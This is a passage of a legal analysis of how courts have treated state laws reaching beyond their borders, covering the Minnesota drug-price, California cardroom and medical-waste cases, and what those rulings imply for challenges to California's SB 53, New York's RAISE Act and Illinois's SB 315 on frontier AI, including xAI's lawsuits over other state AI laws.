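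Requiring a company to report German deaths to California imposes no tax and does not stop Germany from investigating. A later case, *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), offers even stronger support. The Court let California use a multinational group's worldwide income to calculate the share it could tax, despite protests from foreign governments. Counting worldwide casualties to decide whether a company must file a report is a much smaller burden.

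The greater risk is a conflict with American diplomacy. To help Holocaust survivors and their families, California once required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Although that law too only required disclosure, the Supreme Court blocked it by five to four in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on settling Holocaust-era claims. If the federal government agreed with its allies on a confidential channel for reporting AI disasters, a company could argue that a separate report to California undermined it.

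## How courts have ruled since Ross

Lower courts disagree about how much of the old rule against laws that reach into other states survived *Ross*. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a California law that stops some business owners from investing in casinos elsewhere. Three months later the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales in other states. Companies have sued over several state AI laws, but mostly on free speech grounds.

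### Minnesota's limit on drug prices

Minnesota barred makers of generic and off-patent drugs from imposing an "excessive price increase" on any drug that reached a consumer in the state. An increase was excessive if it exceeded $30 for a 30-day supply or a set percentage of the wholesale acquisition cost, which distributors and pharmacies use as the baseline for their own prices. The law applied to manufacturers but not to distributors or pharmacies.

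The Association for Accessible Medicines, a trade group for generic manufacturers, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Neither its manufacturers nor the three largest wholesalers are Minnesota companies. The manufacturers sell in bulk to wholesalers under long-term national contracts and do not control where their drugs end up.

A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's drug-pricing law in December 2023, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed it in June 2025. Judge Kobes (2025), in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, relied on the state's concession that it would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for charging a New Jersey distributor more than the law allowed if the drugs later reached Minnesota. Kobes concluded that Minnesota was therefore controlling prices in other states.

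Minnesota argued that after *Ross* a law that does not discriminate against outsiders is presumptively constitutional. Kobes replied that the Supreme Court had never used the word "presumption" and had not overruled its milk and beer decisions. He also relied on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Walsh*, the 2003 case in which the Court upheld a Maine drug program. He found that Minnesota had done three things Maine had not: regulated the price of out-of-state sales, told manufacturers what to charge wholesalers, and tied prices in the state to prices outside it.

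This reading preserves more of the old rule than *Ross* seems to allow. Justice Gorsuch had explained the milk and beer cases as being about protectionism, but Kobes did not find that Minnesota was protecting local drug makers. He held that a challenger need not show discrimination when a law controls the price of a sale made wholly outside the state.

Kobes also compared the law to the Illinois takeover statute in *MITE*. But in *Ross*, Gorsuch had described *MITE* as a case about transactions between people with no connection to the regulating state. The drug manufacturers, by contrast, held Minnesota licenses, which the state requires of every manufacturer whose drugs are sold there. A state defending an AI law would emphasize that difference.

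Ellison asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It refused on August 1, 2025, in a two-sentence order that gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). He does not appear to have asked the Supreme Court for review, and the usual 90-day period would have ended on October 30. On November 21, under an agreement between the parties, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered a final judgment on the association's first claim in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). The judgment mentions the Eighth Circuit's ruling but no Supreme Court petition.

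Judges have disagreed about similar laws elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts the Fourth Circuit's 2018 decision against Maryland's law with a 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Illinois. The Illinois judge refused to block the state's price-gouging law because the association challenging it was unlikely to prove that the law was extraterritorial.

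The Minnesota decision helps AI developers most when a model reaches New York through another company's service, much as the Colorado manufacturer's drugs reached Minnesota through a wholesaler. But New York does not set the price or any other term of the companies' deal, and Kobes limited his holding to price. A court would have to extend the decision considerably to strike down a duty to publish a document.

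### Cardrooms and medical waste in California

California allows cardrooms, where customers play against one another and pay the house a fee. It bans games in which the house itself plays, such as blackjack, outside tribal casinos. The state also denies a cardroom license to anyone who controls a casino-style business or owns more than 1% of one, even where such casinos are legal. Three cardroom operators who wanted to invest in casinos in other states argued that California was regulating business wholly outside its borders.

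The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Flynt v. Bonta*. Judge Bress (2025) wrote that the court would have been skeptical even before *Ross*, but that *Ross* "sealed it". California was regulating who may run a cardroom in California, and the effect on investments elsewhere, such as those in Nevada, followed from the state's conditions for doing business within its borders. Bress also stressed that the challengers had an obvious connection to California, since they operated cardrooms there.

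The cardroom law applies to gambling businesses "whether within or without this state". It is in the Business and Professions Code, as is the main part of SB 53. A developer arguing for the in-state reading could say that the legislature knows how to extend a provision beyond California and did not do so in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the cardroom law's phrase describes where a business is, so it is of little help in deciding where victims must be.

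The cardroom operators relied heavily on a 2018 decision in which the same appeals court ruled against California. Daniels Sharpsmart, an Illinois company, collected used syringes and other medical waste at a plant in Fresno. California required such waste to be incinerated but had no incinerator that could take it, so the company shipped it to Baltimore. In 2014 it began sending waste to Kentucky and Indiana, where cheaper methods were legal. It shipped about 320,000 pounds in less than three months. California said its rule still applied and imposed a $618,000 penalty for 618 violations.

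Judge Fernandez (2018), in *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith*, held that the company was likely to win because California was trying to control transactions that took place wholly outside the state, after the waste had left. The company had a plant in Fresno and had promised to comply with the state's waste law in return for its permit, but neither fact changed the result. Otherwise, Fernandez wrote, California could regulate the use or disposal of anything, anywhere in the country, if it came from California. Judge Gould, who had written the decision upholding California's fuel standard, joined him.

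| Case | Activity outside the state | Connection to the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Daniels Sharpsmart* (Ninth Circuit, 2018) | Treating waste in Kentucky and Indiana | Fresno plant and state permit | Law likely invalid as applied |
| *Flynt* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Investing in casinos | Cardrooms and state licenses | Law upheld |
| *Ellison* (Eighth Circuit, 2025) | Selling drugs to wholesalers | State licenses, and drugs that ended up there | Law likely invalid |

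All three cases involved a license or permit, so its presence cannot explain these results. Much depends on how a court describes the law. California could have described its incineration rule as a condition of running a plant in Fresno, just as it described the casino rule as a condition of running a cardroom.

Bress distinguished the waste case because what happened to the waste in Indiana had no apparent effect in California, whereas the state believed that mixing casinos with cardrooms caused harm within its borders. The Eighth Circuit gave less weight to local effects, ruling against Minnesota's drug law even though it was meant to help Minnesota patients.

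California told the Ninth Circuit that the waste decision and the 2015 decision on artists' royalties were no longer good law after *Ross*. Judge Bress did not decide the question. The waste decision now has weaker legal support because Judge Fernandez's opinion relied on sweeping language in *Healy* that the Supreme Court later read narrowly. Federal trial judges in California must still follow the decision in cases with matching facts.

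The cardroom operators petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Flynt v. Bonta*, their question was about discrimination against companies engaged in interstate commerce. They did not ask the justices to decide what remains of the rule on extraterritorial laws.

### What the two California cases mean for SB 53

*Flynt* should protect SB 53 when the state applies it to a company in San Francisco, or to a model that an Austin company offers to Californians. SB 53 does not use licenses, but it similarly sets terms for doing business in California, even if some of the compliance work happens in Texas.

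The waste decision helps the Austin company more when California asks about the stronger model it keeps in-house. Fernandez wrote that "some nexus to a state" does not justify regulating transactions wholly outside it. The company would argue that selling Californians a different model is that kind of nexus. California could answer that an escaped model might hurt Californians in a way that waste treated in Indiana could not. This would be a close case, at least until the Ninth Circuit settles whether the waste decision survived *Ross*.

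Under *Flynt*, courts in that circuit applying *Pike* balancing usually accept the benefits a state claims unless they are "illusory", even if a challenger shows a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Bress added that courts have sometimes given safety rules a strong presumption of validity. A developer would therefore find it difficult to win by arguing that published frameworks do little good.

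He did leave developers one possible argument. Even a state law that does not discriminate can impose a substantial burden through inconsistent regulation of activities that are "inherently national" or need a uniform system. Gambling did not qualify because states have long regulated it. States have regulated frontier AI for a much shorter time, and developers would certainly call it national. They would still have to identify an inconsistency, which is hard while the three states impose such similar duties.

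### Suits against other state AI laws

In the memo creating its AI Litigation Task Force, the Justice Department repeated the executive order's commerce clause argument against state AI laws. It did not use that argument in its first major case, over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

xAI had already sued Colorado when the department joined the case on April 24, 2026. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's objections included an exemption for AI systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. As Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains, the department argued that this exemption authorized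 unequal treatment of protected groups without the justification that the Constitution requires.

That is an equal protection argument. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction request, which xAI would file after the state finished writing its rules. The legislature has since repealed the law, so the case is unlikely to produce a precedent on interstate commerce, even if xAI raised the issue in its own complaint.

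The Minnesota case is about AI tools that "nudify" photographs. A state law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Penalties can reach $500,000. Governor Tim Walz signed the law on May 7, 2026, and it was to take effect on August 1. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later.

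News reports from the following weeks seem to contradict one another about whether the law is in force, but they describe different stages of the case:

- On July 31, Judge Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, refused a temporary restraining order, because xAI's long delay suggested that it faced no immediate harm.
- On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement that many headlines described as support for xAI. It criticized the law but took no position on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.
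- On September 4, Frank refused a preliminary injunction as well. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) correctly announced that the law remained in effect.
- On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

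Neither court has said whether the law is constitutional. Frank's ruling rested on delay, the lack of irreparable harm and the public interest. The Eighth Circuit's order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

Extraterritoriality has played no visible part in the dispute over Minnesota's law. AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such lawsuits, lists only free speech claims on its page for *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's main brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), argues that the law regulates a tool and not speech, that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users, and that xAI's losses would be only financial. The Justice Department complained that the law goes further than federal law by punishing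 companies that did not know about an image and making no exception for consenting adults.

xAI could have used the drug-price decision, which binds Judge Frank and went against the same attorney general. Its lawyers presumably thought the free speech claim was stronger, and for a law about images they were probably right. X, Musk's social media company, made a similar choice in 2025 when it sued over Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. It relied on free speech, vagueness and a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

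xAI's suit over AB 2013, California's law on training data, is the closest to a challenge to SB 53, because AB 2013 also requires disclosure. Developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians must publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. A federal judge in California refused to block the law in March 2026. None of those claims depends on where anything happens.

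| Law | Main legal grounds | Extraterritoriality | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | Equal protection (Justice Department) | Not in the department's complaint | State agreed not to enforce, then repealed the law |
| Minnesota, nudification | Free speech | Not among the listed claims | Injunction refused, then granted during the appeal |
| California, training data | Trade secrets, free speech, vagueness | Not among the main claims | Injunction refused |

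A developer could make some of the same arguments against SB 53. The trade secret claim would be weaker because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A compelled speech claim would be more serious. If a court held that California cannot make a company publish its views on catastrophic risk, it would not matter whether those risks include harms in other states.

### Where a challenge to the three laws would go

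None of these suits concerns SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. No challenge to any of the three has become prominent, although someone may have filed one.

A developer that waited until early December 2026 to seek an order blocking the New York or Illinois act before it takes effect on January 1, 2027 would have to explain the delay. By then, five months had passed since Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 and more than eight since New York's amendment became law. Judge Frank counted it against xAI that the company sued 81 days after the Minnesota law was signed. Minnesota's brief contrasted xAI with the challengers to the state's ban on prediction markets, who had all sued within about a week of the governor's signature, one of them before it. Judges in New York and Illinois need not follow Frank, and the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction anyway.

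Federal challenges would go to three different appeals courts.

A challenge to SB 53 would go to courts in the Ninth Circuit, where *Flynt* and *Daniels Sharpsmart* both bind trial judges. Under those precedents, the state has the stronger case for models on sale in California, but the developer does for models that never leave Texas.

A challenge to the **RAISE Act** would go to the Second Circuit. In *VIZIO v. Klee* (2018), that court let Connecticut base recycling fees for television makers on their share of the national market. The case supports New York's use of facts from outside the state, such as deaths in Ohio, to decide what a company must do inside it. A developer would cite *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), in which the court held that Vermont could not restrict sexual material online, partly because publishers had no good way to block only Vermonters. Companies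 can now locate their users far more reliably, and *Ross* has weakened the decision's broader reasoning.

A challenge to **SB 315** would go to the Seventh Circuit, whose precedent is the least favorable to the state of the three. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), Indiana had regulated how companies in other states made the liquid for electronic cigarettes, including their sinks and their contracts with security firms. The court held that Indiana could not directly control out-of-state factories this way. For a Texas company, the part of the Illinois act most like Indiana's rules on security contracts is the audit rule, which requires developers to hire an outside firm and sets conditions for that firm's independence. The act does not tell developers how to build a model.

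The decision predates *Ross*, and the Illinois drug-price case could show how much of it is still good law. The manufacturers took that case to the Seventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a February brief, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026), that the price law is an unconstitutional extraterritorial regulation. A ruling for the manufacturers on that ground would help a developer in Illinois more than the Eighth Circuit's decision does, because federal judges there would have to follow it.

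If an attorney general sued a developer for a penalty in state court, the developer could raise the same constitutional defenses, but state judges do not have to follow federal appeals courts' rulings on those defenses.

Congress could end most of this dispute by passing a statute that displaces state frontier AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Jenner & Block described later efforts to preempt state AI laws as also unsuccessful through spring 2026.
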